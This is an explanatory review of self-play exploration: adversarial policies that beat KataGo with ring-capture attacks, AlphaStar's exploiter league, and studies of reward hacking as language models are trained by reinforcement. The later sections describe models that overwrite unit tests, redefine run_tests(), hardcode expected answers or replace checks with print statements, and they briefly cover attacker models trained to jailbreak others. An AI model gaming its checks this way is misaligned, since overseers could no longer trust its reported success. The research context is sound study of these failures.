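Each of the four games had two players, with either a humanoid body or a four-legged one called an ant. In Run to Goal, the players started face to face and raced to opposite ends of the arena. In You Shall Not Pass, one player tried to block the other. Sumo was a wrestling match in a ring, and Kick and Defend was a penalty shoot-out. The main reward, given only when the game ended, was +1000 for winning and −1000 for losing.

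This reward was too rare for learning to start. A humanoid that moves at random falls over, so it almost never kicks a ball past a goalkeeper. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a temporary shaping reward, which paid agents at every timestep for basics such as standing up and moving towards the goal:

$$r_t = \alpha\, s_t + (1-\alpha)\, R_t.$$

Here $s_t$ is the shaping reward and $R_t$ is the reward for the result, which is zero until the last timestep. The weight $\alpha$ fell steadily to zero over the first 10–15% of training, after which the agents received only the reward for the result.

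Hide-and-seek agents did not need such help at first. Random actions were enough to slide them across the floor, and they received a reward at every scored timestep, so even clumsy movement changed their score. Box surfing was closer to the kicker's problem, because the seekers had to complete a long series of actions before any of it earned a reward.

Agents that received the shaping reward throughout training learned to collect it instead of playing well. Sumo wrestlers stood up and moved to the centre of the ring. Goalkeepers stayed on their feet without defending, and kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. All of these agents lost clearly to agents whose shaping reward had faded out.

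Bansal and colleagues describe no physics exploit comparable to box surfing, but their runs were much shorter. In most of the games, the shaping reward lasted for 500 rounds of 409,600 samples each. If that was 10–15% of training, a full run used between 1.4 and 2 billion samples, while box surfing took about 91 billion timesteps to appear.

### Which opponents to train against

The hide-and-seek study includes little about how the choice of opponents affected learning. Bansal and colleagues found that when agents always met the newest version of their opponent, one side often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Drawing opponents at random from older versions made training more stable.

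To compare the options, they trained Sumo agents against opponents from different parts of the training history, then had the resulting agents fight each other:

| Opponents used in training | Average win rate, humanoid | Average win rate, ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of versions | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| All versions | 35% | 50% |

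Training only against the latest opponent worked worst for both the humanoid and the ant, but the best choice of opponents differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because humanoids from very early in training couldn't stand and so made poor opponents, while even an untrained ant was hard to beat in a small ring.

Even with older opponents, agents that trained for very long became too specialised. They did well against their own training partners but worse against agents from another seed, and their win rates rose and fell as each side adapted to the other. Training three policies together, each against all the others, helped the humanoids considerably but made little difference to the ants.

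Other researchers later trained new agents to beat the published humanoids, and succeeded. But the humanoids were weak players, which may be the only reason they lost. Go was a better test because its best programs are far stronger than people.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

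In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze a copy of KataGo and trained a new program, the adversary, to beat it, a method they call victim-play. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, so it didn't learn to imitate KataGo. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and then against versions that searched more deeply.

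The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then programmed KataGo not to pass until passing was safe, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the attack against this protected version and found a much deeper weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to build a ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. Often the estimate did not drop until one move before the capture.

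The attack used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version of KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already well above the level of the best human players. At 10 million visits per move, which takes KataGo over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%.

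The adversary loses to amateurs, so its success depends on a specific error by KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to exploit the error by studying the adversary's games. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

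### Attempts to train the weakness away

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start some self-play games, about 0.1% according to the project page *Adversarial policies in Go*, from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The change stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network at 32 visits. But after further training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

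In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

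| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic starting positions, December 2023 network | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic starting positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic starting positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
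| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating board positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks in the table all capture a ring. They differ in the shape of the ring and the stones inside it, which hardly matter to a human defender. KataGo learned to defend against the versions it met in training, but not against ring captures in general.

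The defences did make attacks harder. The new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won only 4% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might solve the problem. The main obstacle is the compute needed to find the attacks, which was 18 times the compute needed to defend against them in the nine-round experiment.

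KataGo's public training run was still going in 2026, but the newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. As of December 2026, no published test appears to show a KataGo network withstanding a newly trained adversary. The weakness has become harder to exploit, but there is no good evidence that it is gone.

### Why self-play missed it

In an idealised form of self-play, the players eventually reach an equilibrium that no opponent can exploit. In real training, they reach only the positions that their current strategies lead to. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to find and fix the easy exploits. A harder one can survive if neither side has a reason to steer the game towards it.

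KataGo's own search probably helped to hide the cyclic attack, because the error that makes the attack possible also steers the search away from it. Both sides use the same network in self-play. If that network wrongly gives the player with the ring a 99% chance of winning, it gives the player who could capture the ring only a 1% chance in that line of play, so that player chooses a move that looks better.

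A frozen victim removes this difficulty. Let $a$ be the chance that one player steers towards a cyclic position and $b$ the chance that the other goes along with it. The position then arises in a share

$$a\,b$$

of games. If $a$ is one in a million and $b$ is one in two, self-play produces one example in 2 million games. Victim-play leaves $b$ where it is and rewards the adversary for raising $a$, because the adversary learns from actual wins against KataGo. In self-play, the same wins would also teach KataGo to defend itself, but they are too rare to teach it much.

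Tseng and colleagues also consider self-play a likely cause, since the weakness appeared with a different network design too. They suggest that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration and lets both sides settle into the same misjudgement. But they have not isolated self-play as the cause, and they leave open whether deep learning more generally is at fault.

Self-play can also go round in circles. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) proves that the results of any such game split into two parts. If $\phi(v,w)$ measures how well strategy $v$ does against strategy $w$, then

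$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w) + c(v,w).$$

The term $f$ is a strategy's general strength, like a rating. The term $c$ is the part that depends on the match-up, and it averages to zero over all opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, $f$ is the same for every move, so only $c$ determines who wins. Self-play works well when $f$ dominates, because beating the current opponent then means getting better overall. When $c$ is large, an agent can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another.

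The Go results can't come from $f$ alone, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. No set of ratings can place each of the three above the one it beats. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that such loops become less common as players get stronger, but this one includes a superhuman player.

Wang and colleagues also found that KataGo's weaknesses changed during training, as more self-play removed some and left or created others. An adversary that exploited the latest network did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. An adversary from early in training beat the earliest version but did poorly against both later ones.

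Box surfing was much easier to discover than the ring attack, because seekers shut out of a fort lost nothing by experimenting. The ring attack required a player to make moves that looked bad when better-looking moves were always available.

### AlphaStar's exploiter agents

In StarCraft II, players gather resources and build armies in real time. Many of its strategies form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Training an agent against a mixture of all its past versions is a common way to keep it from forgetting how to beat old strategies, but according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), this did not produce strong enough agents.

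DeepMind therefore trained a league of agents with different roles. The three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, tried to beat every agent in the league. Three main exploiters played against the main agents to find their weaknesses, and six league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. An exploiter could be useful even if its strategy was easy to counter, because the main agents then had to learn the counter.

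Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give the details. The league regularly saved frozen copies of its agents as new opponents, and it ended with almost 900 players. A uniform draw would have given a rare but effective exploit only about one game in 900. The main agents instead met many of their past opponents with a probability proportional to

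$$(1-x)^p,$$

where $x$ is the agent's win rate against that opponent and $p$ controls how strongly training favours hard opponents. If $p$ is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time gets 25 times as many games as one it beats 90% of the time.

The league also reset exploiters to keep them from getting stuck. Once a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its starting weights, so it had to look for a weakness again. League exploiters had a 25% chance of a reset each time the league saved them. Victim-play works in a similar way, but in the league the search for exploits took place during training and the victims could respond.

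Vinyals and colleagues measured the benefit in a smaller version of the league, with one map and one race. Main agents that trained only with each other reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. If ratings alone determined the results, the full league's 284-point lead would mean winning about 84% of games.

The same experiments show that ordinary ratings can hide forgetting. Plain self-play scored 1519, close to the 1540 of the mixed method that DeepMind used. But its win rate against its toughest past opponent averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the mixed method.

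Discovering new strategies took human data as well as exploiters. All the agents started by imitating human games, and training penalised them for moving too far from human play. In the smaller tests, agents without human data reached a rating of only 149. To show why discovery is hard, Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. To benefit from building aircraft, it must follow a precise sequence of instructions over thousands of steps, and a clumsy attempt makes it lose more often.

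AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, but it may still have had blind spots. DeepMind's matches were anonymous, and Vinyals and colleagues note that they did not directly measure how well an opponent could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games.

### Self-play with language models

Some recent studies use language models as players and measure what the models find. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write programs for Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer. The model's weights stayed fixed, while an evolutionary algorithm kept the best programs and prompted the model to modify them.

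Programs that evolved against a single opponent were narrow specialists. Each beat only about 28% of 294 human-written programs, although between them they beat or tied with 283. In other runs, each new program had to fight all the previous winners. As the list of past winners grew, the programs became better all-round players, but separate runs produced programs that behaved more alike.

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) argue in *Foundation Model Self-Play* that self-play often gets stuck on one locally good strategy, so they try to preserve variety directly. In their most promising method, a language model writes new strategies as code, and the algorithm keeps a strong and diverse collection of them. They tested it in a chasing game called Car Tag, among other settings. The method combines competition with a search for novelty, whereas the 2019 hide-and-seek experiments only compared the two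 as alternatives.

Other studies train one language model to make another break its rules. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the attacks became 4.1% more diverse than those of the original model. The original model's perplexity on them, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, rose from 8.62 to 20.00. This means the typical probability it gave to each next piece of text fell from roughly 12% to 5%. The attacks had clearly moved away from what the original model would normally write, but odd wording also raises perplexity, so the increase is weak evidence of new strategies.

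In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained an attacker against a group of defenders that were learning at the same time. They varied the defenders to keep the attacker from relying on one opponent's quirks. In test scenarios unlike those in its training, the attacker found more successful attacks than human experts had. These successes are better evidence of discovery than perplexity, because each attack had to work.

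Wallace and colleagues also had to guard against exploits of the training setup. An attacker could win by changing something a real attacker couldn't access, much as hiders once won by pushing ramps through walls. Automatic checks gave such attacks a reward of zero.

### What self-play explores well

Self-play is very good at finding improvements that matter against the opponents it currently produces. *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, quotes an interview in which David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned the standard opening patterns for the corners of the board. Humans had refined these patterns over thousands of years. The program rediscovered them during 40 days of self-play, then replaced some with its own, which professionals now study. Corner fights occur in practically every game, so the program got plenty of practice at them, and each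 small improvement brought an immediate advantage.

Self-play rarely explores strategies that look bad against current opponents, or situations that both sides avoid. It also struggles to find long chains of actions with no reward along the way, as the kickers and StarCraft agents showed. Box surfing was such a chain, but it solved a problem that the seekers faced in almost every game, so self-play could plausibly find it given enough attempts.

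The six stages of hide-and-seek are therefore not a complete list of what the arena allows. For example, seekers might have missed an exploit that required them to stay away from the fort at first, because with each attempt they would have given up easier chances to see a hider. The missing run against frozen hiders could also test for such exploits if new seekers started against earlier, weaker hiders and worked up to the final ones, as the adversary did with KataGo. In a second test, new hiders could be trained against frozen seekers.

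## Does the pattern recur when language models are trained by reinforcement?

OpenAI never published how often seekers surfed at each point in training. Researchers who train language models by reinforcement can easily count exploits as training proceeds. Typically, the model writes a program and earns reward if the program passes automatic tests. The model can cheat, for example by replacing the tests with its own, and researchers call such exploits reward hacking. They can count the cheats with a second check that doesn't affect the reward.

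Khalifa, Khan and colleagues note in *Countdown-Code* (2026) that studies from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 documented models tampering with tests in production training. Bowen Baker, who led the hide-and-seek project, was first author of the OpenAI study. Smaller experiments have since tracked the rate of cheating step by step during training, some with several random seeds.

Most of these experiments use GRPO, a relative of PPO. The model answers each prompt several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

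$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. One round of attempts, followed by a change to the weights, is a step.

### How fast a rare behaviour spreads

The clearest measurements come from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The company asked a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded those that contained a particular word. The prompt never mentioned the word, so the model had to use it by chance before training could reinforce it. The company ran a separate experiment for each word, with 128 stories per training step.

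The table shows how many steps each word took to appear in half of the stories. The last three columns give the times that the growth laws from policy gradient theory predict, scaled so that "forgotten" takes 11 steps.

| Word | Starting frequency | Observed steps | Plain policy gradient | Rescaled advantages | Replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
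| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 47 | 27 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 147 | 51 | 24 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 220 | 63 | 26 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Just over 100 | 420 | 87 | 29 |

Replicator dynamics fits "midnight" but is much too fast for the rarest words, and plain policy gradient is much too slow. The law for rescaled advantages comes closest overall. Under it, the time to reach 50% from a starting frequency $p_0$ is proportional to

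$$\frac{1-2p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}.$$

This makes sense if the secret word was the main reason some stories earned more than others, unlike surfing in hide-and-seek.

However, the starting frequencies are imprecise. All of them are multiples of 1 in 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" probably comes from a single story. Its true frequency could have been several times higher or lower.

Prime Intellect concludes that there is no frequency below which an exploit is safe, and that rare exploits are "just slow". But even "Tuesday" would have appeared about once every five steps at the start, and the experiment didn't test frequencies close to one in a million.

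Once a word caught on, it spread quickly. In a related experiment, the secret word "silver" went from appearing in almost no answers to appearing in about half within roughly 20 steps. People often infer this kind of takeover from box surfing, but here the researchers added the reward on purpose.

### Repeated runs with hacked unit tests

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) has the largest set of repeated runs, with 325 training runs on programming problems using two sizes of the Qwen3 model. In most runs, the model was told in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its answer. If the model wrote its own function with that name, the training program ran the model's version, and passing it earned the same reward as a correct solution.

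Deng and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the first step at which at least half of all attempts involve hacking. OpenAI's stages had no such explicit rule. They ran eight versions of the training with ten seeds each, and onset varied considerably between seeds. When they split each version's ten runs into two groups of five, the groups' median onsets differed by 24% on average. For one version, the average difference was 45%. If box surfing varied as much, OpenAI's three runs would give only a rough idea of its usual timing.

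One version had a learning rate less than half that of the others, and its error was exactly zero. Runs that never reach onset count as reaching it at the last step, so hacking probably didn't take over in these runs before training ended. A model that learns more slowly may therefore not show an exploit that a faster one adopts in the same number of steps.

The starting rate of hacking didn't by itself determine when onset came. Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach 50%. This doesn't contradict the results for secret words, because Prime Intellect changed only the word and kept the model and prompt the same, whereas Deng and colleagues compared models that also differed in other ways.

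More attempts per prompt could bring onset forward. If a model hacks in a share $p$ of attempts, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts contains at least one hack is

$$1-(1-p)^G.$$

If 0.1% of attempts are hacks, the chance that a group contains at least one is 1.6% for a group of 16 and 6.2% for a group of 64. The larger group is also more likely to include an honest failure to compare the hack with.

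In a second environment, the prompt displayed a few example tests, and passing only those was enough for full reward. At first, faulty programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common, and programs with the expected answers written directly into them were much rarer, but the latter eventually dominated. Writing in the answers works on almost any problem, whereas a faulty program passes only by luck, so writing them in probably succeeded more often per attempt.

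Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that treats training as repeated sampling and reinforcement. For each prompt, it stores only the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. It draws attempts at random and adjusts the probabilities using rules learned from ten real runs of the smaller model. Its predictions of the median onset for the larger model were off by 11% on average, which made them more accurate than estimates from five real runs. Much of the timing therefore seems to follow from how often each behaviour occurs and how strongly success on one problem affects the others.

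Hacking doesn't always rise steadily from near zero. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models rewrite the tests but didn't suggest it. Many attempts did so from the first training step, but most of these failed because the new tests still contained checks that the models' programs couldn't pass. After about 10 steps, the models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. From about step 25, they began rewriting the tests again, now replacing the checks with statements that only printed something, and this soon dominated.

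The same three phases appeared with five seeds for each model. Rewriting was common from the start, but the models still had to discover a version that worked. Until they did, training made rewriting less frequent. Seekers could have gone through something similar if clumsy attempts to use boxes made them miss chances to see hiders in the open.

Models may also learn skills that are useful for hacking before any hacking is visible, so a count of hacks would not detect them. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) describe models learning to judge whether an answer is correct and to predict whether the checker will accept it.

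Models can also lose exploits they have learned. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found that some models learned to hack, fell back to almost no reward, and later learned it again more robustly. They have no explanation for this, but it shows that agents don't always keep a profitable discovery.

### Varying what the model already knows

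The hide-and-seek agents started with random behaviour, whereas a language model may have been trained on text describing an exploit before reinforcement begins. It can then first use the exploit successfully within a few training steps, so the long wait before discovery may disappear.

Khalifa and colleagues varied this prior knowledge directly. Their models had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equaled a target value, and they could edit both the problem file and the test file. Of eight models trained by reinforcement alone, only two learned to cheat, while the others got better at the arithmetic.

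The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. About 1.2% of these happened to contain cheating. The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated when reinforcement began, but most started to exploit the test within 100 steps. At their peak, two cheated in 80–90% of attempts. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

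Fine-tuning could have affected the models in other ways, so Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of examples that contained cheating while keeping the total at 2,000. In three small models, cheating appeared earlier when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. One model reached about 80% cheating in all three cases, so for that model the share mainly affected how long it took. The other two levelled off between 19% and 52%, with the lowest levels when the share was 5%. Prior knowledge of an exploit can therefore affect how often a model ends up using it, as well as when it starts.

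The examples also affected which exploit the models used. A model that had seen examples of cheating almost always overwrote the test. A model that learned to cheat by reinforcement alone changed the required value to one it could calculate, and it cheated on about 60% of problems after training.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, used openly available models to reproduce Anthropic's 2025 experiments. In one version, the prompt described three ways to cheat on programming tests and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most training settings.

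In another version, the researchers left the description of the tricks out of the prompt and instead fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described them. Before reinforcement, the models rarely used the tricks without encouragement, but the rate was no longer zero. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat with both seeds, while neither GPT-OSS model learned to with either seed.

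The GPT-OSS models also knew about the tricks, but that knowledge alone wasn't enough for them to learn to cheat. They did learn to cheat when the prompt also described the tricks. Earlier training may explain this result. OpenAI had already trained the GPT-OSS models to follow instructions and reason, while the Olmo models started from a much earlier stage.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* is a counterexample. The group trained Qwen 3 models on about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and included hints from which a model could work out each exploit. Unless the prompt told them to look for exploits, the models were very slow to learn to cheat, if they learned at all. Yet Deng and colleagues saw a smaller model of the same family start cheating in many runs.

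The number of exploits may explain the difference. A replacement for run_tests() works on every problem in the main *SimHack* environment, so one success can make the same trick more likely everywhere. With 26 kinds of exploit, a success on one problem is much less useful on the next. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to cheat from one problem to another. Box surfing was closer to the run_tests() replacement, since it could work in any arena with a ramp and a free box.

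A first discovery is easier to see in a later experiment by EleutherAI, which tracked GPT-OSS-20b as it was fine-tuned on examples of cheating. The researchers measured how often the model used kinds of exploits that weren't in the examples. During training, the rate rose from 0.03% of attempts at checkpoint 1 to 1.1% at checkpoint 25 and 61% at checkpoint 228. Four kinds, generally more complicated ones, didn't appear before checkpoint 25.

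Most of the early exploits looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, 35 of 56 successful exploits came after reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". By checkpoint 44, only about one in six did. These results show how a behaviour can begin as a by-product of ordinary work and later become deliberate. The rising curve isn't evidence about how reinforcement spreads an exploit, though, because the model learned here from examples and not from reward.

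A model can also discover and repeat an exploit without any change to its weights. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of games with the earlier ones kept in memory, much as the agents in *AgentGarten* kept notes. They often needed several games to find an exploit, then used it again almost every time. Part of this pattern could come from differences between runs, because a run more prone to cheating is more likely to contain both a first cheat and a second.

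### Tasks with no successes to begin with

Prior knowledge matters less when a task is beyond the model's abilities. These cases involve intended solutions rather than exploits, but they are closer to the start of hide-and-seek, when no agent could surf yet.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. The model failed every attempt, so all the attempts in each group earned the same reward and gave it nothing to learn from. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several remedies on a graph-search task, including denser rewards and incentives for variety. None of these worked if the model never produced a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training data worked without any change to the algorithm.

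*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) proposes a way to predict whether a model will adopt a new action. In its experiments with small models in an artificial world, adoption depended on how many groups of attempts were likely to contain at least one success with that action. The model kept its old habits when this number was well below a threshold and adopted the action when it was well above. Near the threshold, the result depended on chance, so a single run could mislead in either direction.

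With $M$ groups of $G$ attempts, and a constant success rate $p$, the expected number is

$$M\left[1-(1-p)^G\right].$$

A training run of 200 steps, with 16 groups of 16 attempts per step, has 3,200 groups. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, about 51 groups contain a success. If one in a million succeeds, the expected number of such groups is 0.05, and about 95% of runs contain no success. The hide-and-seek agents could reach much rarer behaviours because they played hundreds of millions of games.

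Language models can also plateau for a long time and then improve suddenly. *RL Grokking Recipe* describes a model from the Qwen3 family that was trained to write programs for a puzzle game in an unfamiliar programming language. Before training, the model solved none of the problems in 128 tries each, and training without a partial-credit warm-up made no progress. After the warm-up, its success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps, then jumped to close to 100%.

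The model was probably already finding some complete solutions during this plateau. Each step had 768 attempts, so a success rate averaging only 0.1% would have produced about 350 complete solutions before the jump. When the researchers saved successful solutions and put them back into later training, the jump came earlier. That could only help if the model had already found some solutions and ordinary training was making poor use of them, so at least part of the delay came from how slowly training made those solutions more common.

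Huang and colleagues suggest another reason for such delays. On long problems, a model sometimes reaches the right answer by luck despite making mistakes. It still earns full reward, which reinforces unhelpful steps, so much of the early learning signal is random. A seeker that happens to see a hider while struggling with a box could likewise be rewarded for actions that didn't help.

Not every plateau ends in a jump. On a harder family of puzzles, the same warm-up never led to a complete solution. On the original family, practice with easier puzzles helped only when those puzzles required a related skill. Practice in recognising patterns led to near-complete success, but number puzzles of similar difficulty did not. Ramp use may likewise have prepared seekers for surfing by teaching them a related skill.

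Researchers can also measure how much of a first success is luck. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) repeats training from the same saved state, with the same data in the same order, and varies only the random choice of answers. It then checks which unsolved problems get their first correct answer. The same method would work for box surfing if someone saved the hide-and-seek agents during the long plateau and restarted training from that point many times.

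### A checker that never adapts

None of these training runs had an opponent that learned. The tests stayed the same however often a model cheated, so cheating kept earning full reward. But in hide-and-seek, the hiders responded to surfing by locking the spare boxes. Finding an exploit in more than 90% of a language model's answers is therefore poor evidence that seekers surfed in more than 90% of games.

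Cheating did have to compete with honest solutions. When Wu and Tang gave their two models easier problems, one never returned to rewriting the tests. They also limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, and in both models successful cheating took over sooner when the limit was lower.

Prime Intellect found a similar effect with the word "silver" in short texts that had to meet stated requirements, such as a fixed number of sentences. When the model earned the ordinary reward only for meeting every requirement, which it almost never did, the word reached half of the answers in 38 steps. When the model could improve gradually, by earning credit for each of seven requirements, the word took 77 steps. It took only 47 when the ordinary task was so easy that the model had nothing left to gain.

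Seekers shut out of a locked fort were in much the same position as the model that couldn't meet every requirement, because neither could earn any reward with what it already knew. This supports one part of the case for competition, that unusual solutions spread more easily when a problem is hard. But in the language model experiments, people set the difficulty, and the exploits spread without an opponent.
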